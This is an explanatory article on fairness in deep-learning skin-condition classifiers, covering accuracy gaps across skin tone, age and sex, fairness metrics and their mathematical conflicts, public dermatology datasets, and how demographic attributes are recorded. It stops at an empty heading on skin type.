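# Fairness in deep learning for dermatology: classifying skin conditions from images, age and sex when clinical data are scarce

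## What a skin-condition classifier does, and how it can fail some patients

A skin-condition classifier is a computer model that takes an image of a patient's skin and assigns a probability to each condition on a fixed list, such as eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. Many classifiers also take the patient's age and sex. Developers build classifiers with deep learning, by training a neural network on thousands of images with known diagnoses. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers step by step so that the output matches the diagnoses as often as possible.

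The medical reason for building skin-condition classifiers is a shortage of dermatologists. Patients with a skin complaint often see a general practitioner first. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies that put the diagnostic accuracy of general practitioners between 24% and 70%, and that of dermatologists between 77% and 96%.

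A classifier with good average accuracy can still work badly for some patients. Fairness researchers compare its performance across the values of a sensitive attribute, a patient characteristic such as age, sex or skin tone. Patients who share a value of one or more sensitive attributes, such as women over 65, form a subgroup. The fairness gap is the difference in a given performance measure between the best-served and worst-served subgroups. Few clinical datasets have enough patients with each condition in each subgroup to measure this gap.

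### From a photograph to a ranked list

A classifier first passes the image through an encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into a list of numbers called features. The encoder in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) produces 2,048 features per image. Training an encoder from scratch takes more images than most dermatology departments have. Esteva and colleagues therefore used transfer learning: they took a network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network on skin images. Developers have since pretrained encoders on skin images too. *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology* (2024) presents PanDerm, which learned from more than two million images by a method that does not require images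 labelled with diagnoses.

The patient data come in after the encoder. The system of Liu and colleagues accepts one to six photographs and 45 items of patient information. Each photograph passes through the same encoder, and the system averages the results. A smaller network handles the patient information: age becomes a number between 0 and 1, and an item with fixed answers, such as sex, becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the answer. A final layer joins the two sets of features and computes a score s for every condition k. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

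p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), where the sum runs over all conditions j on the list.

Suppose the scores are 2 for basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), 1 for psoriasis and 0 for eczema. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sorting the conditions from most to least probable gives the kind of ranked list doctors call a differential diagnosis. Liu and colleagues kept at most three conditions and dropped any below 0.1, which would exclude eczema here.

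Referral and biopsy are yes-or-no decisions, so the clinic needs a threshold t and acts when the probability of cancer is at least t. The patient in the example gets a biopsy at t = 0.5 and reassurance at t = 0.7. If several conditions on the list are cancers, the probability of cancer is the sum of their probabilities. The network of Esteva and colleagues, for example, distinguished 757 fine classes, and its probability of melanoma was the sum of the probabilities of the melanoma subtypes.

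Patient data raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' classifier by a moderate 4 to 5%. Most of the gain came from a handful of the 45 items, and the three with the largest effect were the type of complaint, a history of psoriasis and how long the problem had lasted. Skin cancer classifiers usually have fewer items to work with. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026), for example, adds age, sex and the site on the body to the image.

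### Two kinds of image, two kinds of label

A clinical photograph is an ordinary camera or phone picture of the skin. A dermoscopic image is a magnified picture that a clinician takes with a lit device held to the skin, and it shows structures below the surface. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, point out that smartphone photographs vary much more than dermoscopic images in lighting, angle and background. But the device is rare outside dermatology clinics, and many common conditions do not call for it. Dermoscopic datasets mostly show moles and tumours, so a classifier for rashes has to learn from photographs.

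Every training image also needs a label, the diagnosis that counts as correct. For a suspected cancer, the label can come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines removed tissue under a microscope. Doctors seldom biopsy rashes. Liu and colleagues instead had three dermatologists review each test case independently and combined their ranked diagnoses by voting. Such panels agreed with one another more than individual dermatologists did (0.73 against 0.62 on the study's scale of agreement).

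Agreement among dermatologists does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) asked three dermatologists to judge photographs of 656 lesions for which biopsy results existed. By majority vote, the three recognised 71% of the malignant lesions. A classifier trained on such votes would also learn their mistakes. Biopsy results can serve as labels instead, but they exist only for lesions that worried a doctor enough to biopsy, so the data leave out the plainly harmless ones.

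### Sensitivity, specificity and the other measures

An invented test set has 200 lesions, of which 40 are melanomas and 160 are harmless moles. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 32 of the melanomas and 24 of the moles.

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags: 32/40 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag: 136/160 = 0.85. The false positive rate is the remainder, 0.15.
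- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 32/56 = 0.57.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a practice where 20 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 16 correct alarms and 147 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to 0.10. Melanoma is rarer in people with dark skin, so the positive predictive value can be lower for them even if the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in every subgroup.

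The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three moles score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The melanoma scores higher in five of the six possible melanoma-mole pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A classifier with a high AUC can still miss every patient with the disease, because its scores can rank patients well and all lie below the threshold t.

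When a classifier ranks many conditions, researchers report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition comes first, and top-3 accuracy, the share in which it is among the first three. If the correct condition comes first in six cases out of ten, second or third in three, and lower in one, top-1 accuracy is 0.6 and top-3 accuracy is 0.9. Common conditions dominate both figures. Liu and colleagues' system had a top-1 accuracy of 0.71, but its average sensitivity across 26 conditions, weighted equally, was 0.60.

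### The first systems and the first evidence of gaps

Esteva and colleagues trained their network on 129,450 images and compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven images. For each lesion, the dermatologists chose whether to biopsy or treat it, or to reassure the patient. The three tasks were to distinguish common skin cancers from harmless growths, melanomas from moles in photographs, and melanomas from moles in dermoscopic images. The network's AUC exceeded 0.91 on all three, and it outperformed most of the dermatologists. The comparison was small, with 33 melanomas in the photographic task, and the paper reported no results by skin tone.

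Liu and colleagues built a system to classify common skin conditions rather than just skin cancer. They developed it on 14,021 adult cases and tested it on 3,756 later ones, all from a service that clinics in two US states use to send photographs to remote dermatologists. On a subset of 963 cases, the system's top-1 accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.63 for dermatologists, 0.45 for primary care physicians and 0.41 for nurse practitioners.

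They also broke the results down by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale (I to VI) of how skin reacts to sun that is widely used to label skin tone. Top-1 accuracy was similar across types II to IV, at 0.69 to 0.72. But the test set had 101 cases of type V and one of type VI, so it barely covered the darkest skin.

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison possible on public data. Annotators assigned skin types to 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions from two online atlases. The resulting dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, has 7,755 images of types I and II and 2,168 of types V and VI, and 25 of the conditions have no type VI image. A network trained only on types I and II correctly classified 15.9% of type III images and 9.0% of type VI images. One trained only on types V and VI correctly classified 12.9%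 of type IV images and 4.4% of type I images. In both cases, accuracy was lower for skin types further from those in the training data. A network trained on a random 80% of all the images showed no systematic pattern across skin types, with accuracy of 15.8% for type I, 28.9% for type V and 15.5% for type VI. The restricted training sets show that a gap can come from the make-up of the training data, but their imbalance was more extreme than developers would normally accept.

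To test existing systems, Daneshjou and colleagues searched ten years of records at Stanford's clinics for biopsied lesions on type V and VI skin. They matched these as closely as possible with lesions on type I and II skin by diagnosis, sex, age (within ten years) and date. They published the 656 images as Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) and ran three classifiers on them, using the thresholds that had suited the classifiers' original data.

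| Classifier | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity, types I–II | Sensitivity, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | poor in all groups | poor in all groups |

ModelDerm's sensitivities mean that it found about 20 of the 49 malignant lesions in the light group and about 6 of the 48 in the dark group. Because the groups were matched, this is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of averages. Some of the gap still depended on the mix of diseases. On common conditions alone, ModelDerm's AUC no longer differed between light and dark skin, but the gap remained for the other two classifiers. All three also did far worse on DDI as a whole than on their original test data, where AUC had been 0.88 or higher.

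Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, although their rules allowed them to infer unrecorded skin tones from a study's country. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* of such models, found the opposite after training on equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, with an AUC of 0.83 on the lightest skin and 0.93 on the darkest. Each group had only 50 test images, but the result is a reason not to assume which subgroup a model serves worst. Raumanns and colleagues also found a difference by age, with classifiers of dermoscopic images doing best in younger patients whatever the age mix of the training data.

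### The public datasets

Most of this research draws on the same few collections. The largest is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also supplies the images for a series of public competitions. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) uses the 2019 competition set and HAM10000, an older set that Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. Google Search users in the United States donated the pictures in SCIN. A donor could send several, so *DermINO* (2025), a pretrained dermatology model, took 10,379 images from 5,033 donations. PASSION comes from sub-Saharan Africa and covers common childhood conditions.

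The *MILK10k* dataset (2025) pairs a close-up photograph with a dermoscopic image of each lesion and covers 48 diagnoses. *JI-ADF* (2026), which presents a model trained on MILK10k, reports that the dataset contains 5,240 lesions from five centres. Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS* contains similar pairs from patients recruited prospectively, before anyone knew the diagnosis.

| Dataset | Image type | Size | Source of labels | Age and sex | Skin tone | Described by |
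|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC archive | Dermoscopic | 81,155 images with age and sex | Biopsy for some, otherwise follow-up or experts | Yes | Not in the 2018–2020 competition sets | Raumanns and colleagues |
| ISIC 2019 | Dermoscopic | 25,331 training images | Mixed, as above | Yes, with gaps | No | *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* |
| HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | 10,015 images | Biopsy for over half; follow-up, experts or microscopy in place for the rest | Yes | No | Tschandl and colleagues |
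| PAD-UFES-20 | Smartphone photographs | 2,298 images, 1,373 patients | Biopsy for part | Age yes; sex missing in 804 records | For 579 patients | *DermINO*, Raumanns and colleagues |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Photographs | 16,577 images | Online atlases | No | Yes, judged from the image | Groh and colleagues |
| DDI | Photographs | 656 images | Biopsy | Used to match patients | Yes, in three groups | Daneshjou and colleagues |
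| SCIN | Donated photographs | 5,033 donations, over 10,000 images | Dermatologists, from the images | Yes, reported by the donor | Yes | *DermINO* |
| PASSION | Photographs | 4,901 images | Dermatologists | Yes | Yes | Gröger and colleagues |
| MILK10k | Photograph and dermoscopic pairs | 10,480 images, 5,240 lesions | Mostly biopsy | Yes | Yes | *JI-ADF* |

The datasets contain less usable data than their sizes suggest. When Raumanns and colleagues removed repeated images of the same patients from their ISIC download, the number of images fell from 69,982 to 35,884. In PAD-UFES-20, only 1,179 of 2,298 records had both a recorded sex and a biopsy result. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) audited Fitzpatrick17k for errors, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) kept 11,394 of its images after removing duplicates. The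 labels in Fitzpatrick17k are also uncertain. A dermatologist who checked 504 of the images for Groh and colleagues judged 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the stated condition and 3.4% wrongly labelled.

Rare conditions are thin everywhere. Of the HAM10000 images 6,705 show moles and 115 show dermatofibromas, a harmless skin nodule.

For *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) merged 29 public datasets into 1,135,082 images. They estimated that 5.8% of the images show skin of types V and VI and 3.0% show children, compared with 43.8% and 31.2% in their worldwide baseline. Hardly any of the images came with a recorded skin type, so the 5.8% figure relies almost entirely on a model's estimates from the images themselves. The true share would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion that these skin types are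 underrepresented.

### Four ways a gap can arise

The training data may contain too few cases from one subgroup. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2022) counted 156 Fitzpatrick17k images of basal cell carcinoma on type II skin and 7 on type VI. Labels may also be wrong more often in one subgroup. In the study by Daneshjou and colleagues, dermatologists recognised 72% of malignant lesions on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Image capture may differ, for instance when one subgroup mostly attends clinics with poorer cameras or when a camera's colour balance suits light skin better. The disease itself may be harder to recognise in one subgroup. Inflammation, for example, is harder to recognise on dark skin because redness shows less. Several of these problems can occur at once, and further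 tests are needed to tell which of them cause a given gap.

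## Choosing what should be equal between groups

A classifier can perform equally across subgroups by one measure and unequally by another. When a disease is more common in one subgroup, some measures conflict mathematically. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding which errors matter most to patients.

### The measures for a yes-or-no decision

Most fairness measures were developed for decisions with two outcomes, such as biopsy or no biopsy. Let Y be the truth (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), Ŷ the classifier's decision (1 for a flag, 0 for none) and A the patient's subgroup. The sensitivity in subgroup a, for example, is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the probability that the classifier flags a patient in that subgroup who has cancer.

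- The subgroup accuracy gap is the highest accuracy in any subgroup minus the lowest, where accuracy is P(Ŷ = Y | A = a).
- Worst-group performance is the lowest value that a chosen measure, such as accuracy or sensitivity, takes in any subgroup.
- Demographic parity holds if the classifier flags the same share of every subgroup, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for all a. The ratio form, disparate impact, divides the lowest flag rate by the highest, and 1 means parity.
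- Equalised odds hold if the true positive rate P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) and the false positive rate P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) are each the same for all a. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this condition and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which covers only the true positive rate.
- Equal predictive value holds if a flag means the same in every subgroup, so that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for all a.
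- Calibration within groups concerns the score S rather than the decision. It holds if P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score and subgroup. Of the patients who score 0.2, for example, 20% should have cancer in each subgroup.

Equal accuracy between groups does not guarantee equal treatment. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that grants every man a loan and refuses every woman, although half of each group would repay. The bank's decisions are right 50% of the time for both sexes, but they violate equalised odds because the true positive rate is 1 for men and 0 for women.

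Comparing AUC can also mislead, because clinics make decisions at a particular threshold. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the winner of the 2020 ISIC competition on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. The AUC was 0.85 in patients under 65 and 0.83 in older patients. At one shared threshold, sensitivity was also similar, at 94% and 97%, but specificity was 54% in the younger patients and 24% in the older ones. The classifier therefore wrongly flagged about three in four of the older patients' non-melanoma lesions. Similarly, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that across 133 chest X-ray classifiers, racial groups within a hospital differed significantly in error rates at the shared threshold but not in AUC.

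### A test with equal error rates in two age groups

Suppose a skin cancer test has 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both younger and older patients, and that 2% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones have cancer.

| Per 1,000 patients | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 20 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 17 | 85 |
| False flags | 196 | 180 |
| All flags | 213 (21.3%) | 265 (26.5%) |
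| Predictive value of a flag | 8% | 32% |
| Cancers among unflagged patients | 3 of 787 (0.4%) | 15 of 735 (2.0%) |

Equalised odds hold exactly, and accuracy is almost the same for younger patients (80.1%) and older ones (80.5%). Demographic parity fails because the model flags 21.3% of younger patients and 26.5% of older ones, a ratio of 0.80. Equal predictive value fails by a wide margin, since a flagged older patient is four times as likely to have cancer as a flagged younger one.

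Demographic parity is a poor measure of fairness in diagnosis when the prevalence of disease varies with age or sex. A perfect test would flag 2% of the younger patients and 10% of the older ones. Its ratio of 0.20 would make it look less fair than the imperfect test in the table, while a test that flagged patients by coin toss would have a ratio of 1, which is perfect parity. If the clinic reached parity by randomly withdrawing 52 of the older patients' flags, it would miss about 17 more cancers. Grazioso and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to look at error rates and predictive values instead.

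Demographic parity has the advantage of not depending on the recorded diagnosis. The other measures are affected by labeling errors, which can be more common in one subgroup. But equal flag rates would correct for poor labels only if the true prevalence were equal across subgroups, which a clinic with poor labels cannot check.

### Why the measures conflict

In a subgroup with prevalence p, correct flags make up p × TPR of all patients and false flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The number of false flags per correct flag is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two expressions equal gives a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show the conflict:

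FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two subgroups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. In the example, raising the younger patients' PPV to 32% at the same TPR would mean cutting their false positive rate from 20% to 3.7%.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer replied that a high-risk label predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Both statements were correct because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

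Calibration conflicts with equal errors too. Suppose a score is calibrated within each subgroup, and in both subgroups the average score is x for patients with cancer and y for patients without it. Calibration makes the average score in a subgroup equal to its prevalence p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If the subgroups differ in prevalence, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves this result and also shows that a score can approximately meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal.

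Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict when prevalence differs between groups. A group's flag rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its prevalence, so groups with the same TPR and FPR are flagged at different rates unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the test is uninformative. Grazioso and colleagues found exceptions with more than two classes, but these require a coincidence between the prevalences and the classifier's errors that would very rarely occur in practice.

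### Many conditions and many groups

A skin classifier may distinguish dozens of conditions, so developers have to adapt measures designed for two outcomes. The simplest way is to compare each condition with all the others combined, which gives a separate sensitivity, specificity and predictive value for each condition.

Dermatology papers often average the results into a single number. *FairDisCo* (2022), a training method for fairer skin classifiers, came with three such measures, and *LesionTABE* (2026) still uses two of them. *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the formulas. Predictive quality disparity (PQD) is the lowest subgroup accuracy divided by the highest. The demographic disparity metric (DPM) takes the ratio of the lowest to the highest flag rate for each condition and averages it over all M conditions. The equality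 of opportunity metric (EOM) does the same with sensitivity:

EOM = (1/M) × Σ [lowest sensitivity for condition i / highest sensitivity for condition i]

Averaging across conditions can hide a dangerous gap. If sensitivity for melanoma is 0.40 in one subgroup and 0.80 in another, and nine other conditions show no gap, EOM is still 0.95. The ratio also does not reflect the level of performance, since a sensitivity of 0.10 in both subgroups gives a perfect score.

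A stricter approach compares the whole confusion matrix, the table that shows how often the classifier gives each answer for each true condition. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) defines multi-class equalised odds as requiring P(Ŷ = z | Y = y, A = a) to be the same in every subgroup for every pair of conditions y and z. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of melanomas in both men and women. It misclassifies the men's remaining melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, which still leads to treatment, and the women's as harmless moles. Sensitivity is equal, but only the women's missed melanomas go untreated. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) describes weaker versions of the condition that allow one kind of error to offset another. The full version requires a lot of data, because 26 conditions produce 650 possible confusions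 in each subgroup.

Grazioso and colleagues tested how closely the gap between groups for one class against the rest matches the largest gap over all classes. They used random forests (classifiers built from decision trees) on data about incomes and student dropout. Taking one class against the rest understated the largest gap by up to 0.40 and in one case overstated it by 0.16. Part of the understatement comes from looking at only one class. In the income data, the largest of the three one-against-the-rest gaps in equalised odds was 0.33, the same as the full measure. Reporting every condition separately therefore avoids much of the problem.

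Pooling conditions can also create a gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of basal cell carcinomas and 60% of melanomas in both sexes. If basal cell carcinomas make up 80% of the men's cancers and 40% of the women's, and the rest are melanomas, sensitivity for "skin cancer" is 84% in men and 72% in women, even though the classifier detects each type of cancer equally well in men and women.

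Pooling subgroups usually hides gaps. If sensitivity is 80% in 95 cancer patients with skin type V and 20% in 5 with type VI, the pooled figure is 77%. Looking at age and sex separately can also miss gaps between their combinations. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in young women and older men but 70% in older women and young men. If the four groups have equal numbers of cancer patients, sensitivity is 80% for each sex and each age group. Grazioso and colleagues therefore treat every combination of attributes as its own subgroup, though these subgroups soon become too small for reliable estimates.

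### Equality by levelling down

A fairness gap shrinks when performance falls in the best-served subgroup. Suppose a developer can choose between three classifiers:

| Classifier | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Classifier B has the smallest gap, but it misses more of the men's cancers than A does and finds no more of the women's. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that the usual way of enforcing fairness encourages it. Developers tend to pick the most accurate model that meets an equality condition. Changing decisions about the patients the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, so the model they pick adds flags in the worse-served subgroup.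 It also removes flags in the better-served one, which benefits nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues observed this in two widely used fairness toolkits on income and credit data. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average sensitivity in every group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some circumstances. For example, an Oregon county stopped issuing all marriage licences while a court dispute over same-sex marriage was unresolved, as a temporary step towards extending the right. But they argue that in cancer screening, finding one patient's cancer does not require missing another's. The argument is less clear-cut when biopsy appointments are scarce, because extra flags in one subgroup can delay care in another. They recognise that following up extra flags takes extra resources.

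Their alternative is a minimum that every subgroup has to reach, such as a sensitivity of 0.85. Developers gain nothing under this rule by making the better-served subgroup worse off, but reaching a given level of equality this way usually lowers overall accuracy more. Choosing the model with the best worst-group performance follows the same logic and selects C in the table. However, the result then depends on a single subgroup, often a small one with a noisy estimate. That subgroup may also score lowest because its conditions are harder to recognise.

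### Performance where health is worst

Even a high minimum performance across subgroups does not account for existing differences in their health. Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, proposed a framework for assessing whether a model works best for the groups with the worst health. The analyst chooses the patient characteristics and a performance measure, finds data on existing health differences, measures performance in each subgroup, and compares the subgroups' rankings by health and by performance. The HEAL metric is the probability that performance tends to be better where health is worse. To estimate it, the analyst resamples the test cases at random many times and counts how often this pattern appears.

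The case study tested a Google classifier for 288 skin conditions on 5,420 cases from adults in the United States and Australia. Performance was measured as top-3 agreement with a panel of three dermatologists. The health measure for race and ethnicity was years of life lost to early death. The measure for age and sex also included years lived with disability.

The HEAL metric was 80.5% for race and ethnicity, 92.1% for sex and 0.0% for age, but 73.8% for age when only skin cancers were included. *HEAL* (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes the low result for age to non-cancer conditions, because people aged 70 and over had the worst health outcomes from these conditions but the model did not perform best for them.

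These percentages show the direction of a difference but not its size. The 92.1% for sex means that the classifier did better for the sex with worse health in 92.1% of the redrawn samples, but the advantage could be tiny. A model can also get a higher HEAL score by doing worse in the healthier group. Schaekermann and Horn compare a model that scores 75% in the less healthy group and 70% in the healthier one with a model that scores 75% and 80%. The first has the higher HEAL score, although it is better for neither group. They therefore add a condition that no subgroup's performance may fall. The metric also does not show whether using the model would reduce health differences, which depend on access to care and treatment as well.

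### When a gap does not show unfairness

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) considered the best possible model, one that returns the true probability of disease given its inputs. Which gaps between subgroups would remain with this model depends on how the subgroups differ.

Giving a model the patient's age can make its probabilities more accurate but its error rates less equal between age groups. Suppose a cancer is more common in older patients but looks the same at every age. A model that receives only the image will have equal error rates in both age groups, but its scores will be too low for older patients and too high for younger ones. If the model also receives the patient's age, the best version corrects the scores so that they are calibrated within each group. It then flags older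 patients more readily, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls for them.

Now suppose the disease is equally common in each subgroup but looks different, as inflammation does on dark skin. Even the best model can then have unequal error rates, because the images contain less information about the disease in one subgroup. More training data would not remove that part of the gap, and patients in that subgroup may need another test.

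Even a real gap can be hard to interpret, as in the New York results. Melanomas made up 10% of the lesions in patients under 65 and 21% in older patients, and some of the networks in the winning system take age as an input. A well-calibrated system could therefore have lower specificity in older patients. But Dominique and colleagues found calibration errors, which they linked to age more than to any other patient characteristic. Their test counted any deviation from perfect calibration, so it does not show how much of the gap these errors explain.

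To separate the explanations, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison. The analyst weights the whole test population to match one subgroup's mix of conditions, then compares performance in the weighted population with performance in the subgroup. In the example with two cancers, this removes the gap between men and women. However, weighting by condition can also hide a flaw in the model. If a classifier is poor at a condition because the training set had few examples of it, and that condition mostly affects one subgroup, weighting removes the resulting gap as well.

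The method also needs test data that represent the patients in the clinic. Biopsy-proven collections are not representative, and doctors may choose lesions for biopsy differently in different subgroups. With such data, neither an unweighted nor a weighted comparison is reliable without assumptions about how doctors chose the lesions.

### From the clinical decision to a measure

A developer can choose a measure in five steps, ideally before seeing any results:

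1. Write down what happens to the patient after each answer, and put a cost on each error. If one missed cancer is as bad as 20 unnecessary biopsies, the errors in the two-age example cost the equivalent of 256 biopsies per 1,000 younger patients and 480 per 1,000 older ones, despite equal error rates.
2. Choose the rate that describes the harm. The share of healthy patients who have a biopsy is the false positive rate. The share of biopsied patients who are healthy is 1 minus the predictive value. The two can point in opposite directions.
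3. Set a minimum standard for every subgroup, and report each subgroup's result alongside the gap.
4. Measure at the threshold the clinic will use, and separately for conditions with different treatments.
5. If there is a gap, repeat the comparison with the same mix of conditions before judging its cause.

| Decision | Most costly error | Main measure | Also check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (order of appointments) | A cancer in the slow queue | Sensitivity for urgent conditions | False positive rate |
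| Diagnosis (ranked list for a doctor) | A confusion that changes treatment | Sensitivity for each condition, and the harmful confusions | Calibration within groups |
| Reassurance (no further care) | Disease in a patient who goes home | Share of reassured patients with the disease | Sensitivity |

In triage, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an early appointment for a harmless mole. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend equal opportunity for this kind of screening, and closing the gap between groups by raising sensitivity. False positives still matter because they lengthen the queue. If the clinic orders patients by score instead of using a threshold, it should also check how many of each subgroup's cancers reach the top of the list. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) shows that groups whose disease is harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores,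 so a ranking can place their cancers too low.

For a ranked list, the harm of an error depends on which condition the classifier mistakes for another. Mistaking one form of eczema for another may change little, while mistaking melanoma for a mole can be fatal. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) follows published guidance that recommends expected cost in such cases, a metric that weights the frequency of each confusion by its harm. Calibration matters if the doctor sees the probabilities, because a score of 0.2 should justify the same concern in every patient.

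Reassurance depends on the cancer risk among patients the test does not flag. In the two-age example, 0.4% of the unflagged younger patients and 2.0% of the unflagged older ones have cancer. A clinic that accepts a risk of at most 1% could use this test to reassure the younger patients but not the older ones, even though the test satisfies equalised odds.

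## Recording age, sex and skin tone

Fairness measures compare subgroups, so their results depend on how patients are grouped. Age and sex usually come from the patient or the health record. Few clinics record skin tone, so researchers often estimate it from the images, which is much less reliable.

### Age

Age is the easiest of the three to record, and most problems come from grouping or deleting it. A wide age band, such as 65 and over, can hide poor results in the very old, just as pooling skin types V and VI can hide a gap between them. Developers can also make a gap look smaller by moving the band boundaries, so they should set these before seeing any results. If the dataset stores age in years, other researchers can use different bands later.

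A dataset may contain no children, or may include them without the ages needed to identify them. Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 181 public datasets of internal images such as X-rays and scans. In the 116 datasets with enough information on age, children made up just under 1% of patients. Sixteen of the 181 datasets reused images from earlier public datasets, and eight of these 16 left out ages that the originals had included.

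Hua and colleagues also trained classifiers on mostly adult chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then ran them on healthy children. Among children under 11, false alarms were more common the younger the child was. A single age band for everyone under 18 would hide this trend.

### Sex

A patient may report their own sex, or a clinician may enter it. *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), which describes a Brazilian collection of smartphone photographs, reports that medical students entered the data at the appointment. The dataset calls the column "gender", but *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* lists it as sex, although the two differ for some patients.

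The 804 records in PAD-UFES-20 that lack the patient's sex must all show lesions other than cancer, because every record of a cancer has complete clinical data. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* kept only complete records, and the 1,474 that remained included all 1,089 records of cancers but only 385 of the 1,209 records of other lesions. This raised the share of cancers from 47% to 74%. Researchers can compare sensitivity between men and women using all the cancers, but they can compare specificity using only a third of the other lesions. A classifier that takes sex as an input could also learn that a missing value means no cancer, which would not help in a clinic that records every patient's sex.

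Most datasets offer only two values for sex, and when there is a third category, it often mixes unrelated people. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that gives early warnings about students, describes a dataset of 168,550 records in which the "unknown gender" group had 154 members. This group combined non-binary students, students who chose "other" or "prefer not to say", and students with no recorded gender. A result for such a small group would be very uncertain, and it would not describe non-binary students in particular.

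### Skin type and skin shade

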